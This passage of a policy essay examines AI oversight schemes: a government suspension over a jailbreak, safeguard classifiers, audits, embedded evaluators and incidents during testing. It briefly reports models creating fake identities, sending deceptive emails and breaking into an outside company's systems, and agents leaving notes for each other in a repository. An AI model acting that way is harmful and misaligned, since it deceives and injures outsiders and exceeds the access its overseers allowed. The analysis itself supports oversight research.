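Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the Commerce Department's letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the government removed one model over an exploit that people could still produce with others.

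An official who feared blame might act that way, because the warning named Fable, and ignoring a written warning is hard to defend after an attack. But the same decision would make sense to an official who thought the Amazon method might unlock Fable's stronger abilities, which the other models lacked. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without the government's own assessment from June 12, which it has not published.

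The suspension led Anthropic to fix the fault that officials knew about. It trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method, and says the classifier does so more than 99% of the time. Programmers bear most of the burden, because the classifier also blocks more of their harmless requests. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses them, the classifier therefore does little to stop someone using that method.

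Anthropic's other promises could matter more. It agreed to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the government adopted such a scale and published its scores, outsiders could check whether it treated similar jailbreaks alike.

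The Fable episode is poor evidence that a review protects a company, because Anthropic had cooperated with testing and still lost its product for 19 days. It is also poor evidence that testing before release catches every fault, since another company reported this one after the launch. CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

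### Approval that nobody gave

OpenAI's delay began when two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

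OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The public got the model 13 days after the partners did. During that time, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The press did not report any change to the model resulting from the tests or meetings.

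A White House official denied a source's claim that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and reports the official's statement that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. But Lutnick had just written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

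The White House official's version would help the government avoid blame after an accident, because in that version the government influenced who got the model and when but approved nothing. This is about as close as the record of AI reviews comes to blame avoidance, although the official also had a legal reason to deny granting permission, because the president's order ruled out licensing. Lutnick instead claimed the approval publicly, which fits Carpenter's theory of reputation better. He wanted every agency to approve GPT-5.6, which could reflect a desire to share the blame or ordinary coordination among agencies with different expertise.

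The restrictions also ended quickly. Both companies knew exactly what the delay was costing them and said publicly that they disliked it. Leaver's model predicts that a reviewer will yield to this kind of pressure, but a reviewer who had finished the tests would also have ended the restrictions.

### A standard that nobody can read

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Trump's new AI executive order*). By July he thought the arrangement might be worse than an approval process like the one for drugs. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), he objected that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Such a process, he wrote, would at least require published reasons and allow appeals.

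Officials had given reasons for both restrictions, and a source told Axios that the government was responding to models with "Mythos-like" abilities and wanted to be sure they had adequate safeguards. But a developer can't tell from such reasons whether its next model will pass. Some tests may reasonably be kept secret, since developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the general criteria. Londoño is right about the missing standard, but he overreaches in reading the episode as a warning to companies that refuse testing, since Anthropic had accepted testing and refused only to pause its release.

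The government agreed on a framework with leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. The framework apparently does not cover models that anyone can download. Officials from several agencies carry out the review together, so outsiders may find it hard to tell who was responsible if the reviewers miss something.

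The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

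Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, which is too late to prevent break-ins during internal testing. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The framework does reportedly limit employees' access to the model during a review.

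### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law has no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also leaves auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence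 to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers. The students found that employers had posted 18 audit reports, and they found 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover them because people made the real decisions. The law left that judgment largely to the employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has nothing to report.

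Nearly all the audits that researchers found had impact ratios above 0.8, but this may be mainly because employers with lower ratios didn't publish theirs. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools and half of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 20 employers with good ratios publish their audits and only one with a bad ratio does, about 95% of the published audits will show good ratios. An employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, because a rejected applicant could use the audit in a lawsuit.

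In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The city had found one possible breach among 32 companies, but the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's compliance reviews and handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

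The city had particular trouble finding breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, republished by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the city has promised to improve.

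The law required little more than paperwork, and most employers could avoid even that by staying silent. A simple remedy would be to require every large employer to file a statement on whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

### California's first year

California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, a year without penalties is not necessarily a failure if officials have learned a lot.

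It is hard to know how much they have learned, because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential and the state does not have to publish anonymized summaries until 2027. Singer and colleagues recommend better outside evaluation and say California needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. As of November, they still considered basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

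One public accusation shows why the level of detail matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the model needed those safeguards only if it could also act on its own for long periods.

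A vague framework commits a company to less and gives it a defense if someone alleges a breach. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. That could mean companies have complied, officials are still investigating, or nobody could prove a breach.

The state is at least gaining expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Experts also join developers. Tino Cuéllar, who also helped write the report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Few people understand frontier models, and a reviewer who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid annoying one.

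### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators see material that the public does not. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The section gave Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

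The review led to a better explanation of the risk, which other people can now check. It did not delay the model, which Anthropic had released in February.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get expanded access, similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

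OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A warning delayed until after a release can't affect the decision to release.

None of these evaluators approves a model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model has adequate safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, senior leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Both arrangements make clear who is responsible, but the chief executives who decide are also responsible for sales.

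The companies also set the standard that these executives apply. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model, not to have reached its "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI's reason was that, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI wrote the threshold and interpreted the results itself. An embedded evaluator can question such a judgment, but the company can still release the model.

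### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

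The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, including safety findings that could help attackers. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees may become more cautious. In the German surveys of managers, defensive decisions were more common where colleagues could not discuss mistakes openly. If employees tell METR only what a manager has cleared, METR's reports will depend more on what OpenAI chooses to reveal, whatever access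 the agreement promises.

OpenAI announced its agreement with METR about five weeks after the dismissals. The timing alone doesn't show whether it wanted to repair its reputation or had been negotiating for months.

### When the test causes the incident

Testing AI models can expose outsiders to harm. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It disclosed the actions and began building tighter controls, according to Nolan.

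In another case, a Meta model broke into an outside company's systems after Irregular, a testing contractor, misconfigured the test. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a closed environment and that Anthropic's earlier incident was of the same type. Whether people call such an event an escape or a configuration error affects whether they blame the developer or the tester, though the harm to the outside company is the same either way.

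These disclosures are among the most useful results of AI testing so far because they revealed behavior that developers and governments need to prevent. They are also a reason to hold evaluators responsible for how they run tests. A safe harbor for good-faith testing should require evaluators to isolate dangerous models from other people's computers.

### Levels of assurance

Auditing a model can mean very different things, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were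 not yet feasible.

METR's review of one section of a risk report fits level 1 best. METR's new access at Anthropic could qualify as level 2 if it covers security, internal use of models and how managers make decisions. The work of OpenAI's assessors might also qualify, depending on the scope of their agreements. The White House review can't be assigned a level while its framework is secret.

| Scheme | What the outsider can examine | Who controls publication | Known result |
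|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | Models that are nearly ready for release | The government and the developer | Further tests and a 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 |
| New York City audits | A hiring tool's selection rates | The employer, which also judges whether the law covers it | Few published audits and weak enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and confidential incident reports | The developer and the state | Published frameworks, but no known penalty |
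| METR at Anthropic | Private documents and, since October, much of what an employee can see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Expected changes to a risk report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The assessors, subject to redactions and requested delays | None yet known |

An audit's level matters for any law that offers protection from liability in return for an audit. If level 1 were enough, a developer could qualify largely with information it had chosen and supplied itself, so one that wanted to hide a fault could still pass. This is better than filing a document nobody reads, but it falls well short of verification.

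An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Officials changed their view of Fable three days after its release, and its safeguards changed within three weeks. A certificate issued at release and valid for a year, as New York's hiring audits are, would have been out of date within those three weeks.

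Some contributors to this proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI. They know the practical problems well, but their organizations could gain from more demand for audits.

### Missing comparisons

These records can show that a review changed a document or a release date, but they can't yet show that it prevented harm. Suppose CAISI reviews 20 models and none causes a serious accident. The risk could still be as high as 14% per model, because at that rate all 20 would avoid an accident about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, the risk could still be nearly 5% per model after 60 models without an accident.

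There is little data on harm, and even less on the harm caused by delay. Nobody has counted the security flaws that programmers left unfixed while Fable was unavailable, or the attacks that the suspension may have prevented. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments know little about how advanced models work and behave beyond what companies have chosen to disclose. Hadfield would require developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, which would give developers a strong reason to comply.

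A register would also help researchers find models to compare. Downloadable models differ from closed ones in too many ways to be a good comparison group. It would be better to compare closed models just above and below the threshold for review, much as the aviation study compared planes just over and under 18 years old. Researchers can't do that while the threshold is secret. CAISI could also randomly choose which models near the threshold get a full review, then track the faults users and outside testers find in both groups over the next six months.
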